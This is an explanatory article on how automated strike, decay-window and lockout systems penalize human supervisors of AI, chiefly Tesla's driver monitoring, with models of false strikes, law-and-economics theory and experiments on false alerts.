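# Automated penalties for human supervisors of AI, and how often they misfire

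## How strikes, decay windows and lockouts work

Many AI systems that drive cars, sort online content or advise doctors still need a person to watch them and step in when they go wrong. In some of these arrangements, other software monitors that person and sounds an alarm when it detects signs of inattention. Some products also record a violation, and enough violations temporarily lock the person out of the AI system. Elsewhere, the penalty is a lower quality score. These penalties sometimes fall on people who were doing what the job required. How often this happens matters because mistaken penalties are unfair and may lead people to distrust the alarms or look for ways around them.

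The *supervisor* is the person who must watch the AI and intervene when necessary, and the *supervised system* is the AI they watch. The *monitor* is the separate system that watches the supervisor and triggers alerts or penalties. In a Tesla, the driver supervises the driving software, and the monitor is a camera in the cabin, a sensor in the steering wheel, or both.

Tesla's penalties are a useful example because the company publishes the rule and has changed it several times. They apply to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the US name for a feature that steers, brakes and changes lanes on most roads while the driver remains responsible. Tesla renamed the feature Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after German objections, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. The penalties also cover Autosteer, an older and simpler lane-keeping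 feature.

### Why punish inattention at all

People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. This was the European Transport Safety Council's main objection when the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's system. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, the campaign group argued that drivers supervise automation less well as it appears more capable, and that monitoring drivers can reduce this effect.

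ETSC opposed the approval, but Tesla and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had already conceded much of this point. In December 2023 Tesla recalled nearly every car it had sold in the US with Autosteer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* says the risk of collision is higher when drivers fail to maintain "continuous and sustained responsibility" for the car. According to a later NHTSA document published by autoevolution, Tesla accepted that its controls might in some circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. The remedy was a software update, which included eventual suspension from Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to supervise it, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*.

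*Finding windows of opportunity*, a study led by Alexandra Mueller of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, partly explains why a system might go beyond alerts. Fourteen people new to partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They learned to answer alerts faster, so fewer alerts escalated. But they also spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more, and the number of first alerts rose. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* adds that the longer drivers had used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after an alert. Mueller still judged escalating reminders very effective at changing behaviour.

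An alert has little consequence if a driver can clear it in a second and then forget it. A lasting penalty is meant to change that, but the study can't show whether it does. All 14 drivers used the same system, so there is no comparison between people who faced a lockout and people who did not.

### From a glance to a suspension

The most recent wording of Tesla's rule dates from August 2026 and stands in Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model 3 owner's manual. In a car with a cabin camera, the steps are these:

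1. The camera watches the driver whenever the feature is on, and the driver cannot turn this off. If the driver repeatedly looks away from the road, the touchscreen shows an *attention reminder*, which disappears once the driver looks back. A phone in the hand also brings one up. If the camera has no clear view of the driver's hands and arms, the screen periodically asks for a slight turning force on the wheel.
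2. If the driver repeatedly ignores these prompts, the car issues a series of escalating warnings.
3. If the driver ignores those too, the feature switches off for the rest of the drive. Tesla calls this event a "strikeout"; owners and reporters mostly say *strike*. A driver who still does not take the wheel gets a continuous chime and flashing hazard lights, and the car pulls over.
4. At the fifth strike Tesla suspends both Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Autosteer for a week. Cruise control and the active safety features keep working.

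Step 3 is a *lockout*, a loss of access to the supervised system, that lasts only for the trip, while step 4 is a longer lockout. Between the two steps, a strike lapses if the driver goes 3.5 days without another, a period called the *decay window*. The driver can check the touchscreen to see how many strikes remain before suspension. The chapter's section on suspension mentions no way to contest one.

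Taking over from the car is never a strike. A driver can disengage the feature by braking, pressing a button on the wheel or steering, and Tesla writes that it expects such disengagements and does not count them as improper use. The supervisor's job is to intervene, and penalizing that would discourage people from taking over when the car drives badly. The feature also switches itself off when a door opens, when the car brakes in an emergency or when something blocks a camera. None of these fits Tesla's definition of a strike, which requires several prior warnings for inattention.

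Tesla counts strikes per car, adding up those of "you or another driver of your vehicle", so an owner who never looks away can lose the feature for a week because of another driver's strikes.

The details differ by car and region. In the edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* for older Model S cars, the limit is three strikes and the monitor checks for hands on the steering wheel. It detects them through a slight resistance as the wheel turns, and also accepts a press of a wheel button or use of the turn signal. The European edition keeps the five strikes and the 3.5 days but defines attention more broadly, as eyes on the road and hands free to take over. The US edition from May 2026 has the same numbers and still uses the term "Autopilot" for strikeouts, although version 14.3 of the software renamed Autopilot to Self-Driving in the car's interface, according to S&P Global's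 *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. Under all these editions, Tesla may permanently disable the feature for people who use devices to fool the monitor.

Tesla's manual does not say how many seconds a driver may look away, and the threshold seems to vary. A reporter for Teslarati, a Tesla news site, tested the monitor in June 2026. The article appears on the same page as Teslarati's *Tesla FSD Beta testers' strikes for forced disengagement counts get reset*. In the driving mode called Hurry, the first alert came about 31 seconds after the reporter first touched the centre screen. In Mad Max, the fastest mode, changing the music or the navigation triggered alerts more readily. A few days earlier, on a previous build and in the calmer Standard mode, the site had recorded 80 seconds of phone scrolling without an alert. These results come from one tester on ordinary drives,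 but they show that the same glance can start the sequence of warnings in one mode and not in another.

A week's suspension can also cost money. InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man's Full Self-Driving For 5 Days* describes an owner who complained that Tesla locked him out for five days while still charging him about $100 a month.

### How the rule changed

The early version was much harsher. In October 2021, Tesla opened the feature's beta (test version) to about 1,000 owners with perfect safety scores. Within days, John (2021) reported in *Tesla will kick owners out of FSD beta program after strikeouts* that strikes could get them removed. Drivers had three strikes. According to Not a Tesla App, a site that tracks the company's software, a driver who used them up lost the feature on city streets until Tesla reset the count, and Tesla had not been resetting it with each new release as testers expected.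 The site suggested letting strikes expire after a set period, such as 30 days, but Tesla did not do that yet. In January 2022, with version 10.8.1, it reset every tester's count to zero and raised the limit to five. Teslarati reported that Tesla reset the counts again later that year with version 10.69.1.

Locked-out drivers had to wait for the next reset. One owner, writing for CleanTechnica (2022), went about 80 days without the feature until a new software version restored it. He then lost it again on the way to work and expected to wait for the next big release.

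In January 2023 Tesla fixed the ban at about two weeks after five forced disengagements. Neff (2023), in *Tesla Announces 2-Week Full Self-Driving Ban To Combat Inattentiveness*, pointed out that this was milder than it sounded, since earlier bans could last weeks or many months, at Tesla's discretion.

Forgiveness for individual strikes arrived in May 2024. The release notes for version 12.4, reprinted in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v12.4*, promised to remove one strike for every seven days without a new one, with the timer restarting at each strike, and cut the suspension to about a week. The same update changed what the monitor measured. Until then it had leaned heavily on steering force, and now the cabin camera took over as the main instrument, but only while it had a clear and continuous view of the driver's eyes. Sunglasses, a low hat brim or a dark cabin sent the car back to a mix of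 camera and steering force. (By 2026 Tesla was writing in the manual that the camera works with sunglasses on.)

In September 2025 Tesla halved its strike forgiveness window from seven days to 3.5. Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* lists the limits at that time as five strikes for cars with a cabin camera and three for cars without, the same as in the 2026 manuals.

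So the consequences of an undeserved strike have varied widely over time. In 2022, a strike stayed on the record until the company chose to clear it, and a fifth could leave a driver suspended for months. Under the present rule, strikes more than half a week apart never add up to a suspension. Owners' complaints from 2022 and 2026 may describe the same fault in the monitor but quite different penalties.

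### Three ways to punish the wrong person

A *false strike* is a strike given to a supervisor who was doing what the job required. It can result from an error in measurement, attribution or the reference answer, and each type of error has a different remedy.

In a *measurement error*, the monitor misreads the supervisor or relies on a poor proxy for attention. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that the monitor "may issue alerts when the driver is attentive" and may also stay silent when the driver is not. Steering force is one such proxy. A driver who watches the road with both hands resting evenly on the wheel may put no turning force on it, which gives the same sensor reading as no hands at all, while someone reading a phone with one hand hanging from the rim passes the check.

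In an *attribution error*, the supervisor gets the blame for a real event that the supervised system caused. Tesla warns in the same document that its car can swerve suddenly even when conditions look normal. Suppose a company car does this and the employer's tracking software logs a violent manoeuvre against the driver's name. The charge is wrong even though the sensor was accurate. To avoid the error, the employer would need a record of whether the driver or the car was steering; a better camera pointed at the driver would not help.

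A *reference error* can only occur where someone scores the supervisor's decisions against an answer key. For example, a content moderator checking an AI filter's decisions might correctly restore a post that the filter removed. If an auditor misread the policy and marked the post as a violation in the answer key, the moderator's accuracy score drops.

Moderation and hospitals have no exact counterpart to Tesla's ladder. Moderators typically work under a quality score, the share of their decisions that match an auditor's, and a low score can lead to retraining or put their job at risk. In hospitals, software warns clinicians about problems such as drug interactions, and clinicians can override a warning they judge wrong for the patient. Instead of issuing a strike, a colleague or committee reviews whether the clinician had good reason for the override. The relative importance of the three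 errors therefore differs from that in driving. The main risk for moderators is a bad answer key rather than a camera that misreads a glance, while for clinicians it is a reviewer who assumes the warning was right.

### Alerts, escalations and strikes

Most of the available figures are for alerts, which come well before a strike. A *false alert* is a reminder shown to a supervisor who was attentive. It becomes a *false escalation* if the warnings grow more urgent while the supervisor is still attentive, and a *false strike* only if they continue until a violation is recorded.

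According to IIHS figures that Wilson reproduces in *Source*, the study's 14 drivers covered a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. They had 16 lockouts in the same month, roughly one for every 240 warnings. About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. A driver can hold the wheel and look at a phone, so that share does not measure how often warnings were false, let alone how often lockouts were.

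Tesla's own figures are larger and have the same limit. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence prepared for European approval, examines 513 million lane changes that the company's software made in North America in late 2025. The monitor had issued a warning in the seven seconds before about 2.5% of them, and a request to look at the road before 0.6%. So in about three quarters of the cases with a warning, the only request was for hands on the wheel. The low percentages show that warnings were rare. Tesla's inference that drivers were attentive is sound only if the monitor rarely misses a distracted driver.

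Nobody appears to have published a count of strikes that separates deserved from undeserved ones, and the false-alert rate is a poor substitute even where it has been measured. An attentive driver can usually end a false alert by looking up or nudging the wheel, so false strikes should be much rarer than false alerts. But errors in successive warnings are not independent. If the camera cannot detect a driver's eyes at the first warning, it probably won't detect them at the next, and the system will then record both warnings as ignored.

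## What theory predicts about penalties that are sometimes wrong

Even an accurate monitor raises many false flags if the people it watches are nearly always attentive. Take 10,000 checks on supervisors who are inattentive in 1% of them. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of these lapses and wrongly flags 1% of the remaining checks:

- In 100 checks the supervisor is inattentive, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
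- In 9,900 checks the supervisor is attentive, and the monitor flags 99 of them.

So 99 of the 194 flags are false, or 51%. The error rates are invented, but the effect is general. It depends heavily on the *base rate*, which here is the share of checks in which supervisors are inattentive. If they are inattentive in 10% of checks, the same monitor raises 950 true flags and 90 false ones, so only 9% are false. If they are inattentive in 0.1% of checks, about 91% are false. As inattention becomes rarer, the number of true flags falls while the number of false flags hardly changes, so the most diligent supervisors have the highest share of undeserved flags.

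Requiring a second flag before any serious penalty removes nearly all false flags if the errors are independent. Of the 95 true flags, about 90 recur at a second check, compared with about one of the 99 false flags. But if half of the false flags have a lasting cause, such as a camera that cannot see the driver's eyes, and recur at the second check, about 50 false flags remain alongside the 90 true ones, and 36% of the double flags are false. In a system of escalating warnings, repeated errors on the same person therefore matter more than the monitor's overall error rate.

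### How much a decay window protects

A strike system also depends on timing. Consider a supervisor who always does the job but receives false strikes at random, an average of *L* per day. After *T* days without a new strike, the system removes one strike and restarts the clock. It locks the supervisor out when there are five strikes on the record. Tesla's current rule for cars with a cabin camera has roughly this form, with *T* = 3.5.

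How long does the supervisor last? If strikes arrive independently, the chance of getting through *T* days without one is q = e^(−LT). Let E(n) be the expected number of days to go from n strikes to n + 1. With a clean record there is nothing to remove, so E(0) = 1/L. With one or more strikes, there are two possibilities: a new strike arrives within *T* days, or (with probability q) the clock runs out and the count drops to n − 1. The average wait until one or the other happens is (1 − q)/L. After a drop, the supervisor has to climb back to n strikes, which takes E(n − 1) days on average, and then faces the original step again. So:

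E(n) = (1 − q)/L + q × [E(n − 1) + E(n)]

Solving for E(n) gives:

E(n) = 1/L + r × E(n − 1), where r = q/(1 − q) = 1/(e^(LT) − 1)

The quantity r is the odds that a strike expires before the next one arrives. Substituting step by step, E(n) = (1/L) × (1 + r + ... + r^n). Adding up the five steps from a clean record to the fifth strike gives:

Expected days to lockout = (1/L) × the sum, for n from 0 to 4, of (1 + r + ... + r^n)

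| False strikes | No decay | T = 7 days | T = 3.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 30 days | 150 days | about 31 years | about 456 years |
| One per 10 days | 50 days | 147 days | 912 days |
| Three per 10 days | 17 days | 19 days | 28 days |
| One per day | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |

Decay protects people who rarely get false strikes, but does almost nothing for those who get them often. The dividing line is r = 1, where a strike is as likely to expire as to be joined by another. With a window of 3.5 days, this happens at about one false strike every five days. Below that rate, the powers of r grow quickly and so does the expected time to lockout; above it, they shrink towards zero. Halving the window from seven days to 3.5, as Tesla did in 2025, multiplies the expected time to lockout by six for someone with one false strike every ten days, but changes nothing for someone with one a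 day.

The formula depends only on the total rate of strikes, deserved or not, so false strikes also affect people who have some real lapses. A driver who earns one strike every ten days and gets no false ones lasts 912 days on average before a lockout. Adding one false strike every ten days cuts the average to 74 days. Most of that driver's lockouts would not have happened without the false strikes, even though half the strikes on the record are genuine.

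These rates are illustrative, and they assume that strikes are independent. False strikes probably cluster, which makes lockouts more likely. Suppose a driver gets five false strikes in one week of low winter sun and none in the following six weeks. The average is still about one every ten days, but the driver is locked out in the first week, and a 3.5-day window barely helps. Decay also doesn't undo the immediate penalty in systems like Tesla's, where each strike ends access for the rest of the drive.

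Road law uses much longer windows. According to ONISR's *Demerit points system* (2019), a driver in France in 2014 regained one of 12 points after six months without a new offence. In a strike system with a six-month window, r falls below 1 once wrongful strikes come more often than about one every nine months. A window that long may be reasonable where mistaken charges are very rare, but it would be harsh where a camera judges a driver's gaze all day.

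### What mistaken penalties do to incentives

Economists of law enforcement have a simple way to work out how errors change behaviour. Let *a* be the chance that an attentive supervisor gets a penalty over some period, *b* the chance that an inattentive one escapes it, and *S* the size of the penalty. The inattentive supervisor expects to lose (1 − b)S and the attentive one aS. The incentive to pay attention is the difference between them:

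(1 − b)S − aS = (1 − a − b)S

A penalty does not deter inattention if paying attention takes more effort than the resulting drop in expected penalties is worth to the supervisor. Missed violations and false positives weaken the incentive equally per percentage point. False positives weaken it because a supervisor who may get a strike anyway gains less by paying attention. *Legal Error*, in the Encyclopedia of Law & Economics, lists two standard treatments in its bibliography: Ivan Png's *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (1986), and Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law* (1989).

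The base rate of inattention does not appear in the formula. With *a* at 1% and *b* at 5%, the incentive is 94% of the full penalty, whether inattention is common or rare. A penalty scheme can therefore deter well even when half of its penalties fall on supervisors who were paying attention, so evidence that it deters does not show that it is fair.

But *a* is the error over a whole period, not per check. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of checks, with independent errors, will flag 99% of attentive supervisors at least once in 500 checks. If a single flag triggered a penalty, supervisors would have almost no incentive to stay attentive. This is a good reason to have escalating warnings before a penalty.

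A company can make up for a weaker incentive with a bigger penalty, but the diligent pay for it. Suppose *a* rises from 1% to 20% while *b* stays at 5%. The incentive drops from 0.94S to 0.75S, and raising the penalty by a quarter restores it. The attentive supervisor's expected loss, meanwhile, goes from 0.01S to 0.25S, which is 25 times as much. Everyone who takes part bears this cost, however careful they are. Some will respond by leaving: a driver can stop using the feature, and a moderator can look for another job. (Hence the subsidies in Png's title: paying people to take part can offset the penalties they will receive by mistake.)

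The two errors also carry equal weight only if people are indifferent to risk. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) showed that if people are risk-averse, mistaken penalties damage deterrence more than misses do, and that loss aversion strengthens the effect. The intuition is that an inattentive supervisor has gained something by slacking, which partly offsets the penalty, so the same penalty hurts more when it falls on someone who made the effort. Laboratory experiments have since tested this prediction.

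Attribution errors penalize a supervisor for something the machine did. If a company car sometimes swerves on its own and the employer charges the driver every time, attentive and inattentive drivers expect the same extra loss. The charge is unfair, but it doesn't weaken their incentive to watch the road. A strike limit, though, can remove that incentive if false strikes are frequent enough. A driver who gets one every day will be locked out in about five days whatever he does, so he no longer gains anything by watching the road.

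Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, put deterrence and exit into one model. A firm screens applicants, some of whom fake their qualifications, and audits a share *p* of them. The audit catches a faker with probability *p* but also wrongly flags an honest applicant with a smaller probability αp. Suppose acceptance is worth 1, faking costs 0.3, the loss from being flagged is 4 and α is one half. Fakers give up once *p* reaches 17.5%, because the expected loss then equals the 0.7 they would gain by faking. Between 17.5% and 50%, additional audits only flag more honest people. Above 50%, honest applicants stop applying too. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call this the "over-penalization trap", in which accuracy is highest when there is just enough auditing to deter cheating and falls as auditing increases further.

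The sharp threshold comes from assuming that all fakers face the same costs. Real supervisors' costs vary, so a little more monitoring would probably deter some of them. A more serious difference is that faking a document is a choice, while much inattention is not. A driver whose mind wanders after two hours on a motorway has not weighed up the penalty, and no value of *S* will keep him fully alert. To that extent, these models overstate what any penalty, correct or mistaken, can achieve.

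Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also asked whether to deter with frequent checks and mild penalties or with rare checks and severe ones. Behaviour in their model depends only on the probability of detection multiplied by the loss when caught, so both can deter equally well. A firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and severe penalties, because checks cost money and fewer checks mean fewer honest applicants lost. A planner who counts that harm prefers more checks and milder penalties, assuming the harm grows faster than the penalty. A company that locks out its own customers bears part of the harm, since some will cancel, while an employer whose moderators cannot easily leave bears less. The model leaves out appeals, which could change the answer by making wrong penalties reversible.

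### Signals that carry no information about effort

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) examines what else should affect a worker's pay when the employer can see only the outcome of the work. Economists now call its answer the *informativeness principle*. An additional signal is valuable to both sides if and only if it carries information about the worker's effort beyond what the outcome reveals. Tying pay to an uninformative signal makes pay riskier without encouraging more effort.

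The deterrence formula gives the same result in a simple case. If a flag is equally likely whether or not the supervisor pays attention, then a = 1 − b and the incentive to pay attention, (1 − a − b)S, is zero. The supervisor still faces an expected penalty of aS just for doing the job.

Holmstrom's examples are close to the case of supervising a machine. If a natural disaster destroys a crop, the farm workers should not be held responsible beyond ordinary risk sharing, because the loss is not evidence of how hard they worked. Another example is a repairman who looks after a machine that can also break down because of a component he has no control over. If nobody can tell which part failed, his pay has to depend on the machine's running time alone. If the employer can tell, the best contract pays him more when the failure was outside his control, and motivating him costs less. For a car that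 swerves, the equivalent information is a log of who was steering. By Holmstrom's argument, an employer that has this log and ignores it is using a contract that is worse than necessary for both itself and the driver.

Holmstrom proved that any informative signal, however noisy, has some positive value if it costs nothing to obtain and use, so the principle is not an argument against noisy monitors. Steering force is a poor measure of attention, but it contains some information if attentive drivers turn the wheel even slightly more often than inattentive ones. The theory does limit how much weight such a signal should have. In Holmstrom's optimal contract, penalties and bonuses depend on how strongly the evidence points to low effort, so a phone in the driver's hand should count for much more than a missing tug on the wheel. A system that records one strike for either ignores that difference,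 although Holmstrom acknowledged that crude two-way contracts are popular because they are simple to run.

Errors in the answer key can make the score reward carelessness, which is worse than making it uninformative. When the key is wrong, a moderator who reads the policy carefully is marked wrong, while one who rushes may match the key by luck. For those items *a* exceeds 1 − *b*, so the incentive to be careful is negative.

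According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists believe the informativeness principle to be the most robust result in the literature on moral hazard (the problem of motivating people whose effort nobody can observe). However, its original form rests on technical assumptions, and Holmstrom himself could not justify in general the assumption that the worker has only one best choice.

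### Judging a record instead of an event

Strike windows have a formal relative in the *review strategies* of Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*. An employer cannot see a worker's effort, only whether each period ends in success or failure, and luck plays a part in both. The employer proceeds as follows:

1. For *R* periods it pays the worker in full, whatever happens.
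2. It then counts the successes. The worker passes if the total is no more than a margin *B* below what a diligent worker would achieve on average.
3. After a pass, a new review begins. After a fail, both sides spend *M* periods on worse terms, and then a new review begins.

Longer reviews protect diligent workers because luck averages out. Suppose a moderator decides correctly 90% of the time and needs 80% to pass. She fails about 7% of the time in a review of 10 decisions, and less than 0.1% of the time in a review of 100. But a fixed pass mark would let her slack off until her accuracy fell to nearly 80%, so Radner made the allowed shortfall in correct decisions grow more slowly than the number of decisions reviewed. As reviews get longer, both the allowed shortfall per decision and the chance of failing a diligent worker shrink. If both sides are patient enough, they can get arbitrarily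 close to the result they would reach if effort were visible.

These results assume that luck in one period is independent of luck in the next. Radner warned that his analysis would not generally hold if the worker observed a random event at the start that kept affecting the results. A lasting fault in the monitor is such an event. If a faulty answer key reduces the same moderator's recorded accuracy to 75%, a longer review makes the wrong verdict more likely: she fails a review of 10 decisions about 47% of the time and a review of 100 about 85% of the time. The decay model has the same weakness, since it too allows for bad luck but not for a persistent misreading.

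*An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses* (Rubinstein, 1979) models a person who may commit an offence on purpose, but who also commits it by accident with a known probability. The authorities cannot tell which happened. In a single encounter, they must choose between punishing innocent people and weakening the deterrent. Over many encounters they can do better by punishing an offence only if the person's past rate of offences exceeds the accident rate plus a margin that slowly shrinks. If accidents happen in 10% of periods, Rubinstein's formula sets the threshold at a little over 15% after 100 periods and a little under 11% after 10,000. Under this policy, an innocent person will almost surely be punished only a finite number of times, and deliberate offending brings no lasting gain.

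The size of the margin is crucial. Without one, the authorities punish even an innocent person infinitely often, because chance keeps pushing the person's record above the average. If the margin is fixed, people can deliberately offend at a rate just below it. A limit of five strikes with no decay is cruder than either, since anyone with a false-strike rate above zero eventually reaches it. Rubinstein's rule is also demanding, because the authorities must know the accident rate. If a company uses the average rate for all drivers, a driver whom the camera misreads twice as often as average will permanently look like a persistent offender.

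Review systems also distort effort. Radner pointed out that a worker who has already met the quota can coast until the review ends, and that one who can no longer reach it may as well give up. He suggested making the penalty longer the further someone falls short. In a strike system, drivers with a clean record have the least to fear from the next strike and those with four strikes have the most. *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* found this pattern in data from Quebec's public insurance plan: drivers who accumulated demerit points became more careful as they came closer to losing their licence. A false strike may therefore make its recipient more attentive for a while, which benefits safety but penalizes someone who did nothing wrong.

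An employer might try to prevent coasting by hiding the running count of strikes. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) found that, under a certain statistical condition, letting only the employer see the performance signals improves efficiency only slightly. This suggests that showing supervisors their strikes, as Tesla does, weakens deterrence only slightly. It also gives supervisors a chance to notice a mistake.

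### When wrongful penalties may be worth accepting

An inattentive driver can kill someone, whereas a false strike usually means losing a convenience for an evening or a week. If one missed lapse does as much harm as 1,000 false strikes, then on a simple comparison of expected harms, a strike is justified whenever the chance that the supervisor was inattentive exceeds about 0.1%. Of the flags at the start of this section, 49% were correct, which is far above that threshold. *Prevention of Crime and the Optimal Standard of Proof in Criminal Law* similarly concluded, for the offence it analysed, that concern for prevention may significantly affect how much proof a court should require, although the result calls for caution.

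Deterrence alone also favours a low standard of proof. Maximizing (1 − a − b) means penalizing on any evidence that is more likely when the supervisor is inattentive than when the supervisor is attentive. The flag in the first example is 95 times as likely when the supervisor is inattentive. Rubinstein's patient approach is of limited use where a single lapse can be fatal, because the authorities cannot wait for a long record before they act.

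This is a good argument for sensitive alerts but a weaker one for penalties, because the 1,000-to-1 comparison assumes that each justified strike prevents the harm of a lapse. If a driver is looking at a phone as the car approaches a stopped lorry, the alarm or the car slowing down may save a life. A suspension the following week can only work indirectly, by making future lapses less likely or by keeping a careless person away from the system. A false alarm distracts an attentive driver for a second or two, so many of them are acceptable. A false suspension does far more harm, and suspensions prevent far less harm than alarms do, which is a reason to require stronger proof for each more severe response.

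Lockouts can also make driving less safe. Whether a suspended driver is safer depends on how well that person drives by hand. If an attentive driver is safer with the software than without it, every mistaken lockout adds some risk to the road, in addition to being unfair. If the software is more dangerous even with an attentive driver, a mistaken lockout reduces risk, but then the case for letting anyone use the software is weak.

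## Controlled experiments on false alerts and mistaken punishment

No published experiment appears to have given people an AI system to supervise, penalized some of them by mistake and measured their later behavior. Traffic and aviation researchers have tested alerts that are often wrong, but participants faced no lasting penalty for ignoring them. Economists have studied the punishment of innocent players in laboratory games, but those games involve no machine. Any conclusion about mistaken penalties therefore has to combine these two kinds of research, and some of the most prominent figures have weaker support than they seem to.

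### Reminders that were wrong 44% of the time

The closest match is a test-track study for NHTSA, *Human factors evaluation of level 2 and level 3 automated driving concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015). Fifty-six people each drove a prototype car for three one-hour sessions. The car steered and kept its distance from other vehicles, while a monitor tracked whether the driver was paying attention to the road. Drivers often looked away because an experimenter in the car had handed them cards with tasks to do on a tablet, such as email or web browsing.

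Eighteen drivers got an attention reminder after looking away for two seconds, 21 got one after seven seconds, and 17 got none. A reminder began as a yellow light. If the driver did not look up, the light turned red and the driver also felt a haptic alert. In the last stage, an alarm also sounded until the driver took the wheel. Nobody explained the monitor to the drivers or told them how to respond.

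Vasquez (2015), a Virginia Tech master's thesis titled *The Effects of a Driver Monitoring System on Drivers’ Trust*, found that about 44% of these reminders were false. Reviewers coded a reminder as false if the driver had been attentive during the two or seven seconds before it, or if the warnings escalated after the driver had already looked back, so the count combines false alerts with false escalations. At that rate, roughly 100 of the 223 reminders drivers got each hour with the two-second threshold would have been false, as would roughly 28 of the 64 they got each hour with the seven-second threshold.

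This was a prototype from more than a decade ago, so 44% is a poor guide to current cameras. The tablet tasks also made real inattention unusually common. The same monitor would show fewer reminders to drivers who mostly watched the road, but a higher share of them would probably be false because there would be less real inattention to detect.

In one of the three sessions, the experimenter secretly made the car drift out of its lane over about three seconds. The monitor stayed silent during the drift, so any benefit of the reminders had to come from habits the driver had already formed.

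| | Reminder after 2 s | Reminder after 7 s | No reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reminders before the drift | 76 | 20 | 0 |
| Of these, false | 36 | 8 | 0 |
| Drivers who looked up | 44% | 80% | 41% |
| Drivers who took the wheel | 44% | 70% | 35% |
| Cars that left the lane | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| "I trust the automated system" (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |

At first, this looks like *alert fatigue*, a weaker or slower response to alerts after many that needed no action. Drivers who had received 36 false reminders did hardly better than drivers who had never seen one. There is also some direct evidence of fatigue. According to Vasquez, the original researchers noticed that drivers responded to the yellow light early on, but some later waited for the stronger warnings, and a few ignored even the alarm to finish a task.

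We can't tell from the table whether the *false* reminders were to blame, though. The share of reminders that were false was similar in both groups, at 47% (36 of 76) with the shorter threshold and 40% (8 of 20) with the longer one. Drivers with the shorter threshold got more false reminders mainly because they got more reminders of every kind. Perhaps 76 accurate reminders would have dulled their response just as much. Vasquez also suggests that frequent reminders may have led drivers to rely on the monitor to know when to look up.

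The 44% reported as looking up in the two-second group also seems to be a mistake. In Vasquez's regression equation, the log-odds of looking up in that group are −0.36 + 0.61 = 0.25, or a probability of 56%. The test statistic in the thesis, 6.19, also fits 56%. It is exactly the value for 7 of 17 drivers looking up without reminders, 9 of 16 with the two-second threshold and 16 of 20 with the seven-second one. (These counts leave out three of the 56 drivers.) If 7 of 16 in the two-second group had looked up, or 44%, the statistic would be about 7.6. The most likely explanation is that someone entered 44%, the share who took the wheel, in both rows. If so, the two-second group did somewhat better than drivers without reminders, and the case for alert fatigue is even weaker. In any case, Vasquez describes the differences between the two groups with reminders as not statistically significant.

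The thesis's best-known result is that drivers with the seven-second threshold were "5 times more likely" to react than drivers without reminders. That figure is an odds ratio. In the seven-second group, 80% of drivers looked up (odds of 4 to 1), compared with 41% of drivers without reminders (odds of 0.7 to 1). The ratio of those odds is 5.7, but drivers with reminders were only about twice as likely to look up. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.33 to 24.62, so the reminders probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The reminders also came too late for most drivers, as 85% of the cars in the seven-second group still left the lane.

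Vasquez expected trust to fall as false alerts increased. Drivers with reminders trusted the system less than those without, but the two-second and seven-second groups trusted it almost equally, even though the two-second group got over three times as many false reminders per hour. The extra reminders mostly annoyed people. Average satisfaction with the number of alerts was 4.7 out of 7 with the two-second threshold and 5.7 with the seven-second threshold. Trust was high in every group, perhaps partly because of the setting. One driver reasoned that the experimenter would not get into a car that wasn't reasonably safe.

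Drivers in this study did not risk a strike. Those who ignored every warning got only an alarm and could finish the email. A penalty might have made drivers respond more quickly, but it might also have made a 44% error rate much harder to accept.

### Alarms that people learn to double-check

Laboratory work on unreliable alarms is older and better controlled. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no help. For the others, a synthetic voice alarm announced failures, and the experimenters told them in advance whether the alarm was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

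| Voice alarm | Failures announced | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 40 | 0 | 3.03 | 0.91 s |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 2.04 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.37 s |

Sensitivity measures how well the students distinguished real failures from normal readings. The response times are for failures that the voice announced or, in the group without a voice, for comparable trials.

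By coincidence, 44% of the alarms (32 of 72) were again false. Students took nearly twice as long to report a failure with this alarm as without it, and they were worse at recognizing one. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect*. The students still responded to the alarm, reporting 93% of the failures it signaled, but they apparently read the gauge first. They also wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

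Students with the false-alarm-prone version also followed the target in the joystick task less accurately than students with the perfect alarm, even in trials in which no alarm sounded. This version never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge when the voice was silent. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people may come to regard the whole aid as unreliable. They also mention that the difference could be due to this group hearing far more alarms. The test-track experiment had the same problem, because the number of reminders and the number of false ones rose together.

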